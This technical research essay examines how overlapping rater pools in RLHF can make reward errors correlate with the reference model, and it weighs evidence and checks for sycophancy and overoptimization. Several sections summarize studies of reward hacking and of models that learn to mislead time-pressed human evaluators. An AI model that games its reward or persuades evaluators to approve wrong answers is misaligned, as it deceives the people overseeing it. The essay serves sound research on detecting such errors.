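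They then used a supervised model to write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward favored agreement, choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic. On the other prompts, it made the answer less sycophantic. Training the model with PPO also made it more sycophantic than the supervised version.

This supports using the covariance condition to predict the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence about its size. Half of the scored responses agreed with the user by design. But a real reference model might agree almost never or almost always, and the slope would then be small. The theory also assumes ideal optimization.

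Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will prefer answers that repeat it. Their experiments did not test this. The overlap here is between prompt writers and raters, not between demonstration writers and raters, but the reasoning is similar because in both cases raters favor text that matches their own beliefs.

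Some reward errors would correlate with the reference model's probabilities even with separate raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically favor familiar text, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that reward models favor the familiar styles of particular language models. Suppose the reward favors likelier responses by adding a bonus of α·ln π_ref(y). The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(1+α/β)·exp(r*/β). With α = β, the reference model's 60–40 split between two equally good responses becomes 69–31, and a 90–10 split becomes about 99–1. A second pool of raters would not prevent this if people in general prefer familiar text.

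### Which effect is larger in real models?

Much of a model's sycophancy seems to be present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested successive versions of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, the supervised model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

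These figures probably make the slope effect look smaller than it is. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 agreed with users 84.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so the supervised score was 92% of the later one. But the benchmark offers two options, so a model that ignored the user's views might still match them about half the time. If we count only agreement above 50%, the supervised score was 83% of the later one. The odds of agreement also roughly doubled, which is a large change but looks small in percentage points because the rate was already high.

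Supervised fine-tuning may not be the cause of the level effect in these models either. On the benchmark that tests whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, all three models scored highest before any fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trace sycophancy to training stages and datasets rather than to particular raters, so we can't tell from their results how much of it came from people who both wrote demonstrations and judged responses.

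Earlier work found similarly mixed results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, reports that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while another, repeating a user's mistakes, showed no clear trend. In a summary under the same title, they add that their model was already sycophantic when RLHF began and that optimizing the reward sometimes reduced sycophancy.

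The answer also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did.

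Yao and colleagues separate how far a user's claim moves a model's log-odds from how confident the model was in its answer beforehand. They point out that a released model may change its answer less often than its pretrained version while giving the claim just as much weight, because it started out more certain. Similarly, the reward pushes the model that hedges 90% of the time exactly as hard as it pushes the others, but that model's hedging rate has little room to rise.

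## What have experiments with unreliable demonstrations and comparisons found?

When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable, preference training adds little to what a model has already learned from the demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, using small language models and hurried people to simulate raters who find the work too hard. One weak source supplied both demonstrations and comparisons, as happens with shared raters. But the experiments can't show how much of the harm came from using the same source for both.

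### One small model writes and judges

Ye and colleagues chose tasks that they could grade and had a smaller model supervise a larger one. They used Gemma (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (70 billion).

| Task | Supervisor | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: math word problems | 2B | 7B |
| GSM8K | 7B | 70B |
| BIRD: database queries in the language SQL | 2B | 70B |
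| SaferPaca: everyday instructions mixed with unsafe requests | 2B | 7B |

The researchers trained the supervisor on correct answers to half of each training set, then had it write demonstrations for the other half. To make a judge, they gave the same pretrained model an added layer that picks the better of two responses. The judge learned from pairs that contained a correct answer and a worse one, which the supervisor had written at one of ten points during its training.

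The larger model learned from the demonstrations first. It became more accurate than its supervisor in every setting, but it reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes and remained much less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers.

The researchers then ran up to six rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote six responses to every prompt, the judge compared them in three pairs, and the researchers kept the 15% of judgments with the highest confidence. DPO added little or nothing in all four settings and sometimes made the model worse. In the first GSM8K setting, accuracy was 35.9% after one round and 34.1% after four.

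Even with the flawed demonstrations, DPO did improve the model when a perfect judge, which checked responses against the known answers, replaced the unreliable one.

Ye and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 10 in the first GSM8K setting to see why the judge mattered so much. Smaller values worked better with the perfect judge, because the model could move far enough from the reference model to unlearn the demonstrator's mistakes. With the unreliable judge, small values led to overoptimization, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement. Those larger values also kept the model close to a reference model that had learned the mistakes.

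Two variants of DPO that allow for randomly flipped labels, cDPO and rDPO, did not solve the problem, reaching 35.3% and 33.9% after four rounds. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods struggle because the supervisor's errors are systematic, coming for instance from faulty reasoning.

### Correcting the demonstrations instead

Ye and colleagues propose a different use for the same comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement (ILR). Each round has six steps:

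1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen.
4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace demonstrations where the judge prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident judgments and stopping at 15% of the dataset.
6. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

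ILR beat DPO in all four settings. In the first GSM8K setting it reached 38.5% after three rounds and 37.9% after four, compared with 34.6% and 34.1% for DPO.

ILR has no KL penalty to keep the new model close to the old one. Each round restarts training from the pretrained model, so the new model need not repeat a mistake that is no longer in the demonstrations. After one round, the ILR model was already much further from the first supervised model than the DPO models were.

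Another possible explanation, that the judge's comparisons were easier in ILR, seems unlikely. In ILR, the judge compared new answers with the demonstrator's, which it had learned to reject. When Ye and colleagues gave DPO comparisons of this kind, accuracy after four rounds was 34.8%, barely better than ordinary DPO.

The judge was still necessary, because accuracy fell on every task when the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without using it. With the judge, the demonstrations became steadily more accurate, so it must have caught some of the demonstrator's mistakes. The judge's and demonstrator's errors therefore overlapped only partly, even though both came from the same pretrained model.

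A judge only slightly better than chance can improve the demonstrations. Suppose that demonstrations and new answers are each right 35% of the time, independently, and that the judge picks the right answer in 60% of the pairs that contain exactly one. If every new answer the judge prefers replaced the demonstration, a right answer would replace a wrong one in 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.6, or 13.7%, of all pairs, and a wrong answer would replace a right one in 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 9.1%. Accuracy would rise by about 4.6 percentage points.

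A shared misconception undermines this calculation because the two answers are no longer independent. Splitting the dataset stops a model from repeating one writer's slip on a particular prompt, but a habit that runs through the whole dataset is in both halves, so both models would learn it and repeat it in their new answers. A judge with the same habit would then often see two versions of the same mistake, and might reject a correct answer if one appeared. ILR should therefore work best on scattered errors and worst on errors that a whole rater pool shares.

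### People under time pressure

In a test with people, Ye and colleagues recruited workers through an online platform to write answers to 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They asked the workers to spend one to two minutes on each answer. They also asked workers on the platform to compare pairs of answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. Each writer answered 15 prompts, so the 1,000 demonstrations needed about 67 writers. Each judge compared 50 pairs, so each set of 1,000 comparisons needed about 20 judges.

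The researchers used this data to train the 70-billion-parameter model with two rounds of DPO and two of ILR, and GPT-4o graded the results. ILR improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO with a large β improved it slowly, while DPO with a small β improved it quickly at first and then leveled off.

Ye and colleagues found that these results most resembled their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Time pressure seems to have harmed the workers' writing more than their judging. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. A model's answer explained that a random forest is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and a worker who compared the two answers chose the model's.

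This result is mildly reassuring about shared raters, because the comparisons could correct the demonstrations even though writers and judges came from the same platform and were both instructed to aim for helpful and honest answers. The result supports the argument that judging is easier than writing when errors come from haste or lack of skill.

The study by Ye and colleagues is much weaker evidence about errors of belief. Time pressure can make people write short or careless answers, but it doesn't give them the same wrong idea of what a good answer looks like. If most workers had thought that a random forest was a kind of woodland, the model would have been less likely to offer the right explanation, and the judge less likely to choose it. Ye and colleagues also don't report how many people did both jobs, so their study provides no comparison between those people and people who did only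 one.

The grading may also have influenced the result. The workers' demonstrations were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. If ILR replaced them with longer ones and GPT-4o graded longer answers more favorably, some of the measured improvement could be due to length.

### Two bad sources, or one source used twice?

The simulations covered three of the four combinations needed to separate unreliable data from shared data:

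| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Unreliable, from the same pretrained model | Little or none |
| Unreliable | Perfect judge | Improvement |
| Only the correct ones kept | Perfect judge | Improvement |
| Unreliable | Equally unreliable, from an unrelated model | No such run |

The first and second rows differ in both the judge's accuracy and its relation to the demonstrator, so the improvement could come entirely from better accuracy. Only comparing the first row with the fourth would show whether a related judge is worse than an unrelated one that makes just as many mistakes.

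It is unclear whether the judge's relation to the demonstrator did harm. Their shared pretrained model probably gave them some of the same blind spots. But the judge had also been trained to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from correct ones, which could have made it better than an unrelated judge at catching the demonstrator's mistakes. Ye and colleagues' results reflect the net effect of these two influences, and they did not measure how often the two models' errors coincided.

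### Why gold reward models miss the question

Most controlled experiments on overoptimization can't fill this gap. They follow Gao and colleagues in letting a large "gold" reward model label the comparisons and define true quality. If r_gold is its score and r̂ is the score from the smaller model trained on its labels, the reward error splits into two parts:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_gold) + (r_gold − r*)

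The first part is the smaller model's failure to copy the gold model, which these experiments measure well. The second part is the gold model's own error, including any mistakes it learned from raters. The experiments assume this error is zero.

In the original experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their starting models on the InstructGPT demonstrations and used InstructGPT's own reward model as the gold model, so the same contractors had influenced both the starting models and the gold model.

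Gao and colleagues also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting model's average score was zero. The results would therefore have shown only the slope effect, even with a perfect gold model.

Later studies added errors to the comparisons, but not errors shared with the demonstrations. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Their reference model was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and their gold model on human preferences.

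If raters choose a hedged answer with probability p, randomly flipping a quarter of the labels changes that probability to 0.25 + 0.5p. A 70% preference becomes 60%, and a 50% preference stays the same. The flips weaken every preference but, unlike a taste the raters share, can't create a liking for hedging.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to study DPO and similar methods. They fine-tuned the reference model on a separate part of a summarization dataset, then used a gold model to label the comparisons and judge the final summaries.

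Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also relied mostly on a gold model, but in one test they used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training comparisons and to grade the results. The measured win rate against reference answers rose from 30.1% for the supervised model to 57.0% after PPO and 70.4% with the new method. Any bias in GPT-4.1 Nano would have affected both the training and the grades.

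Ackermann and colleagues' method periodically retrains the reward model and then measures the KL penalty from the latest version of the language model. In a separate test, they changed only the penalty and kept the original reward model. The win rate of ordinary PPO, as measured by the gold model, rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. With human raters, part of such a gain could be a shared error that builds up from round to round, as in the hedging example.

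The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. That consistency is good evidence about the first part of the error but not about the second, which these experiments leave out. More experiments of the same design would leave it out too.

The design remains in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a released 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the reference, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%.

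Aouad and colleagues also found the pattern when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fit was slightly looser, and they suggest that averaging out the noise may take more comparisons. Errors that raters share would not average out, so the same curve could make extra comparisons from one pool of raters look more useful than they are.

Their theory assumes that the reference model is "reward-blind", meaning that its choice of response is independent of the true rewards. The proof relies on this for the same reason that the KL bound relies on the reference model being independent of the reward error. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations would not be reward-blind if the demonstrators' preferences defined the reward.

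### A related experiment with shared pretraining

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can exploit a reward model more easily when both come from the same model family. They used small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They trained all the reward models on the same set of comparisons, with a third of the responses written by each family, so that no reward model was trained on more text from its own family than from either of the others.

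When all the reward models were trained on 20,000 pairs, the Qwen model reached 86.6% accuracy and the others about 79%. The researchers therefore trained another version of the Qwen model on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to the level of the others. This let them vary the relation between the two models without changing the quality of the reward model, which Ye and colleagues had not done.

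Reward models overrated their own family's answers by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. This gap existed before any optimization and barely changed when the researchers picked the best of up to 256 answers.

They then ran reinforcement learning with the Qwen and Llama models in all four combinations, using three runs for each. The table gives the share of the final gain in learned reward that the gold models did not support:

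| | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen language model | 41% | 43% |
| Llama language model | 61% | 66% |

The two same-family combinations average 53.5% and the two mixed ones 52%. The choice of language model made a difference of about 20 points, compared with 1.5 for family relation. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of family relation at 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 10.

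In this experiment, the starting error was higher when the two models were related, but optimization didn't add noticeably more error. Shared raters could produce the same pattern, but the result doesn't establish that they do. Every reward model learned from labels from the same gold models, and every language model learned from the same demonstrations. The model families differed mainly in pretraining, and no group of raters had taught a mistake to one pair of models but not to another.

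The experiment also shows that equally accurate reward models can make very different mistakes, so matching accuracy isn't enough to make two sources of comparisons interchangeable. The Qwen and Llama reward models used for reinforcement learning were both 79.8% accurate. Language models trained with the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained with the Llama reward model did so in 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

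### A two-by-two experiment on shared raters

An experiment could isolate the effect of shared raters by crossing two sources of demonstrations with the same two sources of comparisons:

1. Divide raters at random into pools A and B. Give them different instructions on something that doesn't affect quality in the chosen task, such as whether to open with a caveat.
2. Have both pools write demonstrations for the same prompts, and fine-tune one reference model on each set.
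3. Collect response pairs in equal numbers from the two reference models. Have both pools judge all of them, and train one reward model on each pool's judgments.
4. Match the two reward models' accuracy on questions with known answers, if necessary by training the better one on fewer comparisons.
5. Run reinforcement learning on all four combinations with the same β, and measure quality without using either pool's judgments.

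The accuracy check should use the same mixture of responses for both reward models. A reward model may be less accurate on responses from the reference model trained on the same raters' data, because both models learned those raters' mistakes. Matching accuracy separately for each combination of reward model and reference model would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

The result of interest is the average of A–A and B–B minus the average of A–B and B–A. Each pool writes once and judges once in each average, so a general difference in skill between the pools largely cancels out.

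To get a prediction from the formula for ideal training, suppose that hedged and plain answers are equally good, and that pool A hedges in 70% of its demonstrations and pool B in 30%. Also assume that each pool's reward model gives a bonus of β to the style its raters prefer.

| | Judges' favorite style before training | After training | Recorded KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pool writes and judges | 70% | 86.4% | 0.074 nats |
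| Different pools | 30% | 53.8% | 0.122 nats |

Sharing raters makes the judges' favorite style 32.6 points more common in the final model. But with shared raters, the style increases less during training, by 16.4 points instead of 23.8, and the recorded KL divergence is also smaller. If the researchers set each reference model's average score to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, they would conclude that sharing raters reduces overoptimization. They need to report the error before and after training on a common scale.

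With 1,000 test prompts for each combination, the standard error of the 32.6-point difference would be at most about 1.6 points if the prompts were independent. This accounts only for the choice of prompts and responses, and different rater pools or instructions might give a different result. A single pair of pools could show that shared raters can matter, but the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several pairs to estimate how much they usually matter.

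A cheaper version could replace the pools with two small models from different families and use the tasks from Ye and colleagues. Each model would supply both demonstrations and comparisons, which would fill the empty row in the table of Ye and colleagues' conditions. The researchers should also record how often each model prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones, since two unrelated models may still make many of the same mistakes.

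With human raters, a second version could give both groups the same instructions. Any effect would then come from the habits of particular people, whereas the first version would also capture the effect of the instructions. An error common to everyone the researchers could hire would appear in all four combinations and cancel out of the comparison.

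## Would the usual checks notice a shared error?

Developers can't run a two-by-two experiment on every model, so they rely on routine checks. They measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, agreement between raters, win rates against other models, and KL divergence from the reference model. All of these can look good while an error shared across the rater pool grows, because the raters who made the error usually also supply the standard used to check for it.

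What a check can reveal depends mainly on where its answers come from:

| Source of the answers | Random noise | Individual error | Pool-level error | Population-wide error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons by the same raters | Yes | No | No | No |
| New raters from the same pool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A second pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known correct answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

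### Judgments from the same raters

Suppose hedged and plain answers are equally good, but raters choose the hedged one 73% of the time. A developer tests two reward models on new pairs of this kind. The model that has learned to favor hedging correctly predicts 73% of the raters' choices. The model that correctly scores both answers the same matches their choices only 50% of the time, as chance would. The check therefore favors the reward model with the error. A calibration test would also miss the error, because the first model gives the hedged answer a 73% chance of winning, and raters choose it 73% of the time.

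Bai, Jones and colleagues ran a more demanding test at Anthropic, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized language models against one and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other.

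We can write the two reward models as r* + c + u₁ and r* + c + u₂, where c is the error they share and u₁ and u₂ are the errors specific to each half of the data. The difference between their scores is u₁ − u₂, so c cancels out. Bai and colleagues split the comparisons rather than the workers, and at one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so even one worker's habits could appear in both halves.

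A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting language model will be, even when the standard used to measure accuracy is right. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the true standard for the others. More accurate reward models generally produced better language models, with a rank correlation of 0.61 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

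Agreement between raters can be misleading because it rises as their shared error gets stronger. If two raters have no preference between hedged and plain answers, they will agree on half of the pairs by chance. If each chooses the hedged answer 73% of the time, they will agree on 61% of pairs, and if each chooses it 90% of the time, they will agree on 82%.

Disagreement among annotators is more informative, but it may not show up in the reward model's scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

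Win rates have the same weakness as accuracy. In the earlier example, the model with shared raters hedged in 64.4% of its answers and the model with independent writers in 23.2%. If β is 1, the raters who like hedging would prefer the first model about 60% of the time, although its answers are no better. The recorded KL divergence would also be small, so the developer might conclude that a small change had brought a solid improvement.

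### InstructGPT's three tests

Ouyang and colleagues went beyond these checks by testing whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own raters' preferences. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the fifth group. Since guessing would give 50%, about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over chance carried over to new raters.

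To evaluate the finished models, the researchers hired raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They ranked the models much as the training raters did and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

In the third test, the raters' instructions changed. During training, they had put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

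Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models had not simply overfitted to the training raters, and the evidence supports them. If a few eccentric people had determined what the reward model learned, its accuracy would have fallen much further on the fifth group. The researchers had chosen the original raters partly for agreeing with them, but new raters who had not been selected this way also liked the results, which strengthens the case. InstructGPT also kept its advantage when the priority was reversed, so that advantage did not depend on judging it by the rule used in training.

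These tests are much weaker evidence about errors that the whole pool shared. All five groups went through the same recruitment and screening and followed the same instructions, so a taste common to everyone would have helped the reward model predict the fifth group's preferences as much as those of the other four. The separate raters came from the same vendors and presumably followed the same evaluation instructions. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training raters, so high agreement did not depend on screening.

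GPT-3 was also easy to beat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.73 points. If 0.2 points of that came from a taste that outsiders did not share, they would still prefer InstructGPT about 82% of the time, which is within the reported margin of three percentage points. The researchers also compared their models with a supervised model, but it had learned from the same team's demonstrations, so a habit that both models picked up from those demonstrations could largely cancel out in the comparison.

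None of the three tests varied who wrote the demonstrations. They could show that other people liked InstructGPT, but not whether the model would have been different if other people had written the demonstrations.

InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows how such an error can escape formal tests. Ouyang and colleagues noticed it while using the model. Their evaluation form had eleven yes-or-no questions on problems such as invented facts and harmful advice, but none on excessive hedging. The instructions for the final evaluation did discourage one form of it. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to reject the premise, not reply that the matter was unclear. These instructions may have made the raters less tolerant of hedging than they had been during training, but the published results do not separate hedged answers from plain ones.

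### Judges from outside the pool

Bai and colleagues compared their crowd workers' judgments with those of Anthropic researchers and found poor agreement, about 63% on average. They had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They had also selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring their agreement with researchers, because they expected good writers to be good judges.

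It is hard to know how much of this disagreement reflects different standards, because individual choices are noisy, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained on the workers' choices. This suggests some of the disagreement was noise that averaged out in training.

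A developer can separate noise from a difference between pools by also measuring agreement within each pool. Suppose that for a given pair, a rater from pool A chooses the first response with probability p and a rater from pool B chooses it with probability q. Then

average agreement within the pools − agreement between the pools = (p − q)²

If pool A chooses hedged answers 73% of the time and pool B 50%, agreement is 61% within A, 50% within B and 50% between them. Average agreement within the pools is therefore about 5 percentage points higher than agreement between them, which is 0.23², the square of the difference between their preferences. Averaged over many pairs of answers, this gap gives the mean squared difference between the pools' preferences, but it does not show which pool is right.

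Touvron and colleagues used a different outside check for Llama 2, scoring the chat model with a more general reward model trained on public datasets as well as with its own. They worried that the chat model might learn to score well on its own reward model without satisfying people. They report no divergence, and suggest that regularly updating the reward model may have helped.

This is better evidence than a test on Meta's own comparisons, because the public data came from other organizations' raters. But the separation was incomplete, since Meta also trained its reward models on public comparisons. Touvron and colleagues also don't report how large a divergence they could have detected. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project predicted only 53.8% of the choices in Meta's helpfulness test, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness model. That gap could come from differences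 in the preferences each model learned, how well it learned them, or the kinds of conversation it was trained on.

Meta also had GPT-4 compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's, since its own reward model might favor Llama 2. Llama 2's advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. We would expect this drop if Meta's reward model shared some of Llama 2's errors, but ordinary overoptimization could also cause it. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the content standards for the safety evaluations by human raters were probably biased toward their own models.

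Two reward models can agree because they share a bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 opinion-survey questions, and the paper compared these scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to favor the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups.

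The result is a reason not to count another public reward model as a fully independent judge, even though it concerns opinions on survey questions rather than judgments of an assistant's answers, and three of the seven models came from one organization.

Average accuracy can also hide where a reward model fails. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) tested a reward model on its four training datasets and two outside ones, and found it significantly worse at predicting people's preferences on subjective examples, where more than one response could be right. A developer checking for a shared taste should therefore report accuracy on these examples separately from accuracy on those where one answer is plainly better.

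### When raters approve wrong answers

A second pool of raters does not protect against a weakness that people in general have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

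Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often they approved answers that were wrong:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard after training. They still used the full three minutes on the story questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

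The story questions used different sources for the examples, training judgments and final evaluations, so the increase did not require a shared rater pool. The programming experiment is closer to what happens when the same raters train and evaluate a model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

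In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

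They fixed these problems for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model that could fit the full story, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems. In the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, however, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

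The original researchers defend the setup in a reply included in that version. They say truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique is convincing on the story questions, and the figures for that task are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the critique is about why the model learned to argue for wrong answers, not whether evaluators accepted more of them. Without an answer key, the researchers would have seen only that approval had gone up.

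### How to detect a shared error

The simplest step is to label each demonstration and comparison with a code for the rater who made it. *PEBS* (2026) points out that standard reward-model training pools the comparisons and drops who made them. With the codes, a developer could calculate how often each rater hedges when writing and how often the same rater prefers hedged answers when judging. Among 40 raters, a correlation between the two rates above about 0.31 would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

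The developer could also repeat InstructGPT's five-group test, leaving out each group's demonstrations along with its comparisons. If the reference model or the reward model changes a lot when one group is missing, that group's habits affect the model. Neither analysis would reveal a taste that all the raters have to the same degree, because there would be no variation to measure.

Finding that kind of error requires a second pool of raters with different instructions, as in the two-by-two experiment. Both pools should judge some pairs that differ only in the suspected trait, which ordinary samples from the trained model may not include. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates more generally that existing ways of collecting comparisons can miss certain preferences.

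The second pool also needs enough people. If each pool has 20 raters and makes 400 judgments, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same rater, the standard error of the difference between the pools is about 6 percentage points, and a gap between 73% and 50% would be clear. With only five raters in each pool, the standard error rises to about 10.5 points.

Checking against known answers can reveal even errors that all raters share. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred responses with broken web links, though a program could have checked the links. They also tested their reward models on comparisons written by Anthropic researchers. One model did well overall, with 86% accuracy, but was wrong with high confidence in three cases, each time scoring a polished answer with misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance.

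A developer could look for hedging by asking questions with clear answers and counting how often the model avoids giving one. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They reported the share of answers that were truthful and the share that were both truthful and informative. The difference between the two is the share that avoided a falsehood without telling the user much. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so its hedging did not cancel out its gains on these questions.

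Some answer keys are human judgments too. For the story questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people had decided each answer without a time limit. This removes mistakes made in haste, but not necessarily a misreading that most people would share. Other questions have no answer key, such as how long a letter of condolence should be or how gently to correct a user. For those, a second pool of raters may be the best check available.

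## What would make the reference model more independent, and at what cost?

Besides checking a finished model, a second pool of raters can write the demonstrations, so that different people shape the reference model and the reward. Developers could instead change the reference model, limit how much it learns from the demonstration writers, or replace the judges with a program. Almost nobody has tested these remedies against errors that raters share, so the case for most of them rests on theory and arithmetic.

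### Separate people, then separate pools

The dataset has to be split by rater, rather than by prompt as machine-learning researchers usually do, because one rater's taste can affect the answers to both sets of prompts. The cheapest way is to have half of the existing team write demonstrations and the other half judge comparisons.

Having one group of raters write the demonstrations and another judge the comparisons need not reduce hedging in the trained model. Under the formula for ideal training, the final log-odds of hedging are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward's hedging bonus divided by β. Suppose that β is 1, and that a rater's preference for hedging shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether that rater writes or judges. Group A's average shift is 0.8 and group B's is 0.2. If everyone does both jobs, the demonstrations contribute about 0.5 and the comparisons another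 0.5. If A writes and B judges, they contribute 0.8 and 0.2. The total is 1.0 in both cases, so the model hedges equally often.

The split does change what the KL divergence means. A's demonstrations contain no information about the individual tastes of people in B, so a bound that assumes independence is valid for individual errors. The developer can therefore trust the bound more, even though the model is much the same.

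Improving the reference model requires more people or more varied people. The table uses the same addition and gives the average squared shift in the final model, in arbitrary units. It sets the population-wide error and the variances of the individual and pool-level errors to 1, and leaves out random noise.

| Who writes and who judges | Individual | Pool-level | Population-wide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
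| The same 40 people do both | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 8.10 |
| 20 write, 20 others from the pool judge | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 8.10 |
| 40 write, 40 others from the pool judge | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 8.05 |
| 40 write, 40 from a second pool judge | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 6.05 |
| 40 from each of two pools do both | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 6.05 |

Doubling the team within one pool barely reduces the total, while adding a second pool cuts it by a quarter. The total is the same whether the two pools specialize or share both jobs. But if they share both jobs, the reference model again contains information about its judges, and the KL bound has the same problem as before.

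Individual error matters more when a few people do most of the work, so assigning different people to the two jobs is most useful on such a team. If one rater did a quarter of each job and 39 others shared the rest evenly, the individual part would be about 0.31 instead of 0.10.

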